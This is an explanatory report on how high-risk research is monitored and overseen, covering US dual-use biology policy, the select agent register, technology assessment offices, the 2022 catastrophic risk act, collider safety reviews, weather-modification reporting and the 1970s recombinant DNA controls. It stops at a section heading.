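# Who watches high-risk research: monitoring of emerging technology for catastrophic risk, and the record of dual-use research oversight

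## What it means to monitor research, and where research can be stopped

Some research could contribute to a catastrophe, through a laboratory accident or because somebody uses the results to cause harm. Many bodies watch parts of this research. Funding agencies read proposals, safety committees review experiments at their own institutions, and a federal register in the United States records who holds certain dangerous pathogens. But so far nobody watches American pathogen laboratories as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has asked more than once for a single federal body to assess the combined risk of the country's high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the government had not carried out that recommendation by December 2025. The question of whether anybody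 watches the whole also arises for the makers of synthetic DNA and the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a national or global scale, such as a pandemic, that would kill very many people or disable a society. The closest wording in current US research policy is "significant negative societal consequences", from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). That standard is much lower. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would meet it, and trade losses in an important farm commodity could too.

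Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results or products could also cause harm. Taken literally, that covers much of biology, so US policy from 2012 to 2025 singled out a smaller part, dual use research of concern (DURC), for review. The 2024 definition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) reproduces, covers work that someone could misapply, with no modification or only a minor one, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

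Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. For most biologists, the phrase describes routine methods of finding out what a gene does. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) point out in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that people also use it for much riskier experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts. A rule based on the broad definition would cover much of ordinary molecular biology. The value of the riskier work is disputed. Of eight experts whom GAO interviewed, seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments.

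Monitoring means keeping track of what research is under way and where it is heading. Oversight includes the power to change or stop the research. A body can do one without the other. An office that surveys new technology for a parliament may follow a whole field but control none of it, while a journal editor can reject a paper without knowing what other research is under way in the field. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes one of the principles of the July 2026 policy, which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out in a newspaper article: "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks". If everyone monitors their own work, somebody still has to collect what they observe to form a full picture.

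### Accident, misuse and harmful information

Rules on risky research address three dangers, including accidents and deliberate misuse, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Biosafety covers the training, equipment and containment that keep a pathogen from accidentally infecting laboratory staff or escaping. Biosecurity aims to prevent deliberate misuse by using locks, background checks and inventories to keep dangerous material away from people who would steal or release it.

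Harmful information is harder to contain, because a published finding can help a malicious reader even if nobody has spilled or stolen anything. One article in GAO's review, for example, mentions a 2001 mousepox experiment that led to fears that terrorists might apply the same approach to smallpox.

None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from the riskier kind of gain-of-function research. However, one of the eight experts said that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several possible explanations. Oversight in this field therefore rests mostly on judgements about what could happen, and people who weigh those judgements differently want very different rules.

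### Six places where someone can see a project and stop it

In a hypothetical case, a virologist at an American university wants to know why one strain of a livestock virus spreads faster than another. Some of her experiments might produce a virus that spreads better than the original. She applies for a federal grant.

The funding agency sees the project first. At NIH, the scientists who judge a proposal's merit also flag biological hazards, and if they recommend it for funding, staff go through a checklist for safety issues. Another federal funder, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), has a panel consider whether the proposed experiments could make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Under the July 2026 policy, the virologist must also attest in writing whether her work falls into a category that the government will not fund. Funding is a strong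 control point because these checks happen before any work begins, but the agency is reviewing a plan and has to rely heavily on how the applicant describes it.

Her own university is the next check. Its institutional biosafety committee reviews the safety of laboratory work with genetically modified or hazardous organisms, usually after a biosafety professional has looked at the proposal. The university also sets the containment level, from 1 (ordinary work at an open bench) to 4 (the most dangerous pathogens). No outside body knows the laboratory as well, but the committee sees only its own institution, and the Congressional Research Service notes that such programmes vary widely with an institution's expertise, resources and culture. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers at a workshop in Nevada to discuss a new federal policy.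 Participants also saw room for variation, complaining that the policy's wording was so loose that two universities could apply it quite differently.

The virologist then needs materials. If her virus is on the federal list of dangerous pathogens, she cannot lawfully hold it without registration. If she orders synthetic DNA, the supplier may check the sequence and the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes federal guidance that recommends such checks, and a White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers. A supplier can see the order, but not the experiment it is for or what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

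When the work is done, the researcher sends a paper to a journal. The editor and reviewers can see the results, so they can judge better than anyone before them whether the information is dangerous. But by then the laboratory has already run any risk of an accident during the work, and the virus exists. The July 2026 policy suggests only that editors "could consider" a stricter review, and an author rejected by one journal can try another or put the manuscript online.

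Export is the fifth control point. If the researcher wants to send samples, or some kinds of technical information, to a colleague abroad, she may need a licence under export control regulations. Licensing officials look at the item, the recipient and the destination. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also require a licence, but much research that stays in the country does not reach licensing officials.

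The last point at which research can be stopped is release, when something is put into use outside the laboratory, such as a vaccine on the market, a modified organism in a field, or an AI model on the internet. Who checks depends on the product. A new vaccine for people needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Oversight of AI models is much looser because Congress has enacted no law giving federal agencies broad authority over their development and use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes.

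### Law, funding condition and guidance

These controls differ in force as well as in timing. A law binds everyone it covers and carries penalties. A funding condition is a policy that an agency writes into the terms of a grant. It binds only those who take the money, and an institution that ignores it may lose that grant or later ones. Guidance is advisory, and nobody is penalized merely for disregarding it. But guidance can become a funding condition. The main American manual of laboratory safety, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, is advisory, yet some agencies require their grant recipients to follow it.

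Most American oversight of risky biology belongs to the two weaker categories. The Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, apart from a programme for certain listed agents. It repeated the finding in November 2026, four months after the government replaced its research policy. It also observed that many existing rules were responses to particular events, which helps explain why they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

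Defenders of the present system argue that it provides adequate oversight at a reasonable cost, and that heavier rules could push research to more permissive countries. Participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop feared that rules covering only federally funded work might push research to less regulated places, both within the country and abroad. Both concerns are predictions about how researchers would behave, and the second is an argument for extending the rules beyond federally funded work.

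### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the Federal Select Agent Program as the partial exception. The program is a legal register of the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, and Congress gave it its present form in 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly and must review the list at least every two years. The list had 68 entries in August 2024.

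Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register, regardless of who funds the work. Staff undergo a federal security check. The institution must write plans for biosafety, security and emergencies, and officials inspect the site. The institution also needs approval before it transfers an agent to another laboratory, and certain restricted experiments need federal review. Violations can bring civil penalties.

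Because registration is compulsory, the Federal Select Agent Program can publish figures that the rest of the field lacks. For 2024 it counted 230 registered entities, 196 inspections and 8,902 people with active security clearances, and it denied access to 18 people. It received no reports of theft. Of nine reported losses, eight were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other case. There were 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness, death or spread. These are the programme's own figures and depend a good deal on honest reporting by laboratories, but they allow comparison from year to year. The programme also depends on annual budgets. A 43-day lapse in government funding in autumn 2025 limited its work and delayed some inspection reports, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026).

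It has two larger limits. First, it covers only listed agents, and a newly altered organism may not be on the list. The Congressional Research Service quotes critics who object that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". Second, it shows only the facilities that register. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a second-hand summary of a CDC notice, reports that listed agents have been found at least 100 times since 2003 in facilities not registered to hold them. That figure needs checking against the notice, but such finds are to be expected in a system that relies on people to come forward.

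### The same project with private money

Suppose now that a foundation pays for the virologist's work, so no federal agency reads her proposal. Her university's biosafety committee still reviews her experiments, because the university receives NIH money for research of this kind and the NIH rules on genetically modified organisms apply to the whole institution. Under the July 2026 policy, the university must also report privately funded work in the riskiest categories to its main federal funder once a year. The funder may therefore learn of the project months after it began, and it cannot stop the project by refusing a grant.

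If she moves to a company that takes no federal money, many more of the controls stop applying. The company can choose whether to have a biosafety committee. The July 2026 policy "strongly encouraged" such institutions to adopt equivalent procedures and warned that failure to do so could count against them if they later seek federal funds. She does not have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and no editor will see her results if the company keeps them secret. Only the legal controls remain. The register applies if her virus is on the list, export controls apply if she sends material abroad, and product approval applies if the company wants to sell a vaccine. If the virus is not on the list, nothing leaves the building, and no foreign colleague receives controlled technology, none of the six control points would necessarily bring the project before a federal official.

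Nobody knows how much research is in this position. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which estimated that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that research is dangerous enough to need review, and it will remain unclear while private laboratories have no general duty to report it. Both GAO and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, have recommended extending oversight to private work in some circumstances. An executive order of May 2025 called for a strategy to do so, but according to the policy that followed in July 2026, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

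### Five questions to ask of any system

Systems of oversight look very different from one field or country to another. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers a review? It may be a name on a list, the expected result of an experiment, the source of the money or, for AI models, the amount of computation used in training. A list is easy to apply and goes out of date. A test based on expected results can cover new dangers, but it depends on someone's judgement.
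2. Who must be told, and when? A report to a university committee before the work starts is worth more to prevention than a report to a ministry a year later, though the ministry can see across institutions.
3. Who decides? The person who learns of a risk may have no power to act on it, and a funder that wants the results has a reason to be lenient. The 2024 US policy, which a new administration withdrew before institutions had to follow it, would have barred officials who report directly to the head of the funding unit from its department-level review panels.
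4. Who is out of scope? The virologist's move to a private company is one answer. Purely computational work and research abroad are others.
5. How does anyone know whether it worked? The absence of a disaster is weak evidence, because disasters of this size are rare with or without good rules. Better evidence would include how many projects reviewers saw, what they changed and what they missed. GAO found in 2026 that the US health department does not always publish key information on its risk reviews, and recommended that it do so. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

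## Bodies that survey technology as a whole, and one-off safety reviews

No American office has ever had the job of monitoring all new technology for catastrophic risk. The closest was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. It studied one subject at a time, usually at the request of a congressional committee. Since then, the British government has published a broad assessment of the country's worst risks every few years, the American government has published only one assessment of global catastrophic risk, and physics laboratories have ordered safety reviews of individual machines. An old American law also requires people to tell the government before they try to change the weather.

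### The Office of Technology Assessment

Around 1970, Congress was voting on a supersonic airliner and on missile defence, and most of its technical advice came from the agencies seeking the funding. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave Congress its own advisers by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its governing board. Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study.

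A full assessment usually took between one and two years. A small staff team wrote it with help from contractors and an advisory panel that included both independent experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The report set out options for Congress and what each would involve, but did not recommend one. OTA published about 750 reports, and a few dealt directly with catastrophe. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) examined what attacks of different sizes would do to American and Soviet society. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) compared how many people nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could kill.

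In its last years the office had about 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they started with Congress's own budget. Critics of OTA complained that its reports often arrived after the vote they should have informed, and that other agencies did similar work. Some also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led an attempt to save the office and narrowly failed. Congress withdrew the money but never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House voted in 2019 to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

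GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. It ran a trial assessment in 2002 of the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and in 2019 it set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team writes long assessments with policy options, much as OTA did, publishes two-page briefings on new technologies, and audits federal science programmes. It takes subjects one at a time, as OTA did, and has no standing duty to compare technologies by how much harm they could cause.

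### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

Congress came closer to addressing emerging technology as a whole in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of the U.S. Code. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the risk of human extinction. It lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. It also lists "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", a description of the subject as broad as any in an American statute.

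The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to coordinate an assessment within a year and must repeat it every ten years. They must work with sixteen groups of senior officials, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Agriculture, which helps run the federal register of dangerous pathogens, but the secretary may add others.

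Congress requires the report to give expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones. The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years, explain what limits the government's ability to judge the risk, and propose ways to assess it continuously.

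The Senate committee's version of the bill would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, according to *Senate Report 117-254*, but the enacted law creates no such committee. The law also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so the department cannot use it to make a laboratory or company disclose anything.

Homeland Security and FEMA turned to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the department. The result is dated 2024. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, puts its publication about two weeks before 13 November, roughly ten months after the statutory deadline. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined six hazards and reached these conclusions:

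| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Makes other catastrophic risks worse; could destabilize society and government or leave people disempowered | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Global devastation, possibly human extinction | City-sized damage about every 100 years; country-sized about every 100,000; global about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation |
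| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly; possible extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Warming of 2°C likely, but not a global catastrophe; over 4°C put at less than 1% | Good near-term temperature predictions, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
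| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Human behaviour raises the likelihood; science may lower the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen; weak on when, where and with what global effects |

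Willis and colleagues expected the risk from asteroids and volcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade. They expected the other four risks to rise because of human activity, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would rise.

The evidence is best for natural hazards, whose likelihood doesn't depend on human decisions. Over the act's 30-year window, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 500, based on the annual figure, and the chance of an asteroid that causes global devastation is about 3 in a million. No comparable figure exists for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. Better evidence would have to come partly from laboratories, but many private ones have no general duty to report what they do, as the last section showed.

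The assessment also covers less than Congress asked for. Of the act's "emerging technologies", it covers only AI and the use of synthetic biology to cause a pandemic. Its summary gives no combined estimate of the risk, and Willis and colleagues included a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". There is a good case for that choice, since a precise number for the chance of an AI catastrophe would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever supplied it. But Congress had asked for expert estimates with their uncertainties, and without them it will be hard to tell in ten years whether the risk has changed.

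The assessment's options for reducing risk include dealing with unsafe laboratory experiments and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, but it does not specify which agency should act. It proposes no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because how one might unfold is too uncertain. It recommends that governments make plans where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it is not.

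The act also requires the department to add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans, with a strategy for keeping civilians alive in a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military can give little help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and a report to Congress is due within a year after that. But Congress set no deadline for the annex itself, so those deadlines do not start until the department adds it.

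As of late 2026, there is no public sign that it has done so. A list on FEMA's website in March 2025 includes annexes on power cuts, biological incidents and space weather, but none that matches the act. FEMA does not say the list is complete, and it noted in 2024 that it keeps some plans off public systems because they contain sensitive information. There is also no known public record of the exercise or the report. FEMA has had fewer people to do the work. GAO found that more than 4,300 employees left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, 55 percent more than in the year before, and that the agency withdrew its strategic plan. This does not prove that work on the annex stopped.

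The next full assessment is due in December 2033. By then the 2024 findings on AI will be nine years old.

### Britain's risk register and horizon scanning

The British government publishes its assessment more often and looks less far ahead. The National Risk Register, which first appeared in 2008, is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2023 edition covers 89 risks. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. They assess malicious acts over the next two years and all other risks over the next five.

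This helps a council or a hospital decide what to prepare for, but it is poorly suited to assessing catastrophic risk because the scales stop too early. The highest band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed 20 million. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 percent, so it groups a risk of 1 in 600 with a risk of 1 in a billion. The grid also has no place for a line of research that might become dangerous in fifteen years.

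In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticized the government's classified risk assessment for looking only two years ahead for every kind of risk. The government then extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks. In July 2025 it published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which describes 26 slower pressures on the country, including some from technology.

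Britain's Government Office for Science has run foresight studies since 1994. Its staff gather specialists on a subject, such as flooding or the future of cities, and work out how it might develop over several decades. Parliament has a small office of science advisers, founded in 1989, which looks for subjects that members may soon have to debate. Both offices pick topics that already interest someone in government, and neither keeps a register of risky projects or has any power over research. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models but does not monitor other technologies.

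### What is public about intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies follow technology, but the public sees mainly what they choose to publish. The US National Intelligence Council issued a report called *Global Trends* every four years from 1997 to 2021. The last edition looked ahead to 2040 and discussed AI and biotechnology. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that she was closing the group that wrote the report. In 2011 the intelligence community's research agency began a programme that automatically searched scientific papers and patents for signs of emerging fields. The Central Intelligence Agency set up a mission centre in 2021 whose subjects include new technology.

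The published material deals mostly with what foreign governments might do with technology. Outsiders cannot tell whether any agency also assesses the danger of accidents in civilian research, at home or abroad.

### Safety reviews of particle colliders

Some of the most careful public reviews of a possible catastrophe were of machines that almost certainly posed no danger. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In a letter published in *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether the collider could create a black hole, and a British newspaper then reported that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to investigate these risks.

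Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), considered three ways the collider might cause a disaster. It might make a black hole that grew, tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They dismissed the black hole because the collisions are far too weak to produce one under known physics. For the other two, they supported their theoretical arguments with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years at comparable or higher energies without destroying it.

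CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ordered its own study for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2003, six physicists reported that they could find no basis for any conceivable threat. On black holes, however, they relied largely on the expectation that tiny ones evaporate at once, which physicists have good theoretical reasons to believe but have never observed. As the machine neared completion, CERN commissioned a second review, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues published in 2008 as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They drew on a long technical paper in which Giddings and Mangano examined what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

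That paper dealt with a weakness in the argument from the Moon. A particle made when a cosmic ray strikes the Moon or the Earth moves very fast and may pass straight through, whereas one made when two beams collide head-on could be slow enough for gravity to capture it. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes of the dangerous kind. Cosmic rays should have made such black holes there too. Astronomers can see very old stars of this kind, so either cosmic rays and colliders do not make these black holes or the black holes grow too slowly to matter.

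Nobody outside the laboratories had to approve any of this. Press attention triggered the first review, and in all three cases the laboratory that wanted to run the machine chose the reviewers. Busza led one of the experiments at the Brookhaven collider, and four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. The few people able to follow the calculations were mostly particle physicists, so some overlap between the reviewers and the laboratories was hard to avoid. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists, also examined and endorsed the 2008 report. Opponents sued in federal court in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics.

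Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that nobody had asked how small a risk would be small enough. In 1999 a separate group of physicists at CERN had put the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven below about 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of exactly that size would equal 120 expected deaths, before counting future generations. The true risk may well have been zero, but no regulator would approve an ordinary factory with 120 expected deaths.

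### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, three researchers at Oxford, raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster, and let A stand for the safety argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The total chance of disaster is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Safety reports usually give only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

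As an invented example, suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that arguments of this quality contain a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 in a billion to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is therefore about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the calculation until it gives 1 in a trillion would barely change the total, because the overall risk can't be lower than the part that comes from possible error.

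A flaw may lie in the underlying theory, in the way a model simplifies the world, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction. Their calculations were probably competent apart from that assumption.

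The formula does not show that colliders are dangerous, because a collider may still be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. The result depends on P(X|not A), which is hard to estimate. In the example above, an estimate of 1 in a million would give a total of only about 2 in a billion.

The physicists' best reply is the evidence from cosmic rays, which does not depend on knowing in advance what a collision will produce. Even if the theory of evaporating black holes is wrong, old white dwarfs have survived being hit by cosmic rays. In the formula, a second argument reduces the chance of disaster given that the first has failed. Two arguments that each fail 1 time in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, would both fail only 1 time in a million, and the second part of the sum in the example would fall to 1 in 10 billion. The gain is smaller if they share an assumption, for instance about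 what cosmic rays are made of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg accepted that the 2008 work was thorough, but they did not think it should settle the question.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could not have observed the destruction of their own planet. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005). If planets were often destroyed, observers would most likely find themselves on one that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed rather late, and from this they calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind happen to a given planet less than about once in a billion years. The survival of white dwarfs raises less of a problem, since astronomers would still have been alive to notice if the stars were missing.

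Most dangerous research has no natural precedent like cosmic rays, which have caused collisions like those in the physicists' experiment many times. The particular virus that a laboratory proposes to make may never have occurred in nature, so reviewers in biology rarely have a second argument as strong as the one from cosmic rays.

### A duty to report weather modification in advance

The collider laboratories could have started their machines without telling any government about the risk, but anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States must report it to the Secretary of Commerce under a law Congress passed in 1971. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects the reports. It requires operators to file at least ten days before work begins, stating the purpose, place, dates and materials, and to file again during and after the project. Unlike most oversight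 of biology, the law also covers privately funded work.

The weakness of NOAA's reporting rules for weather modification is that they only provide information. NOAA cannot refuse permission for a project, and it does not assess whether the project is safe or likely to work. The maximum fine for deliberately failing to report is $10,000. The rules exempt some activities, including religious ceremonies intended to modify the weather.

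Most reports come from cloud seeding, which is done mainly in western states. Operators release particles into clouds to bring more rain or snow. The rules also cover releasing gases or aerosols to change how much of the Sun's energy the Earth absorbs, so they apply to experiments in sunlight reflection. This is a proposed way of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or brightening clouds over the sea. Large-scale use could alter rainfall in countries that never agreed to it.

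Make Sunsets, a small American company, has tested the law most directly. It releases balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles, and sells "cooling credits" to fund them. The quantities are far too small to affect the climate. After the company's first launches, in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, and the company moved to Nevada. It says it reports its American launches to NOAA. Those reports are public, but in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency still demanded that the company explain what it was releasing, where, and under what authority.

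A project can be reported to the federal government without the people nearby hearing about it. In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the particles might brighten clouds. City officials said they had not known about the experiment in advance. They ordered a halt in May, and the city council voted in June against letting it resume, although the city's consultants had found no significant health risk. Several states have since stopped relying on disclosure. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025.

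## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar meeting and the NIH Guidelines

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included kinds that members of the group had planned themselves. The pause led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and then to the NIH Guidelines of 1976, the safety rules that NIH still attaches to its grants. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines.

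### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg shelved the plan. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and Berg chaired the committee that did so.

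The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. The signatories asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged caution with DNA from animal cells but did not ask for a halt. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research.

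The moratorium was not legally binding, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed it. Compliance was easier because the moratorium lasted only about seven months and few laboratories could yet do the work.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

TIME's *Doomsday* reports 134 scientists at the conference, and the National Library of Medicine reports 150. Some lawyers and journalists also attended. That June, the organizers published the conclusions in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). They wrote that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment.

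They described four levels of risk. Work at the lowest level required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. At the highest, the laboratory needed airlocks, showers for departing staff, and treatment of its air and waste. Researchers could also add a biological barrier by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but they had to test that the bacteria were weak enough before relying on them.

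The scientists agreed to defer experiments they still judged too dangerous for the facilities of the time. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They expected to revise all of these judgements, upward or downward, as evidence came in. They also asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, because very little existed.

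### The system that NIH built in 1976

NIH had already created the advisory committee that Berg's group wanted, and the committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended. It became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and it drafted the guidelines that NIH published in June 1976.

The guidelines sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and how much a researcher knew about it. Random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required stricter containment than frog DNA because they were more likely to carry a hidden virus that could infect people. The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the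 other, for example by using weaker bacteria in a less secure laboratory.

The guidelines divided responsibility among the researcher, the institution and NIH. The researcher assessed the experiment and trained the staff. A committee at the institution, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, checked the facilities and later took over most approvals. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the NIH director on new kinds of experiment, exceptions and changes to the rules. The earlier pause on experiments had been voluntary, but NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the guidelines.

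### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a dispute over local research decades before Alameda's officials learned in 2024 of a cloud experiment already under way in their city. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its own scientists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, brought the dispute to the city council, which held its first hearing on the day NIH published its guidelines. The council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 and P4 work. It also set up a review board of residents who did not work with recombinant DNA, among them nurses, a doctor and an engineer.

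After several months of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with extra precautions. The following month, the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH rules binding on all recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, whoever funded it, and banned P4 experiments. It also created a city committee to oversee the research.

A group of lay people learned the subject well enough to reach a moderate decision, although many scientists had feared that local politicians would ban the work or regulate it badly. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance applied to private companies in the city, which had no federal duty to follow the guidelines because Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. From 1980 companies could voluntarily submit projects to NIH for review.

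### How the rules loosened and the national committee lost its work

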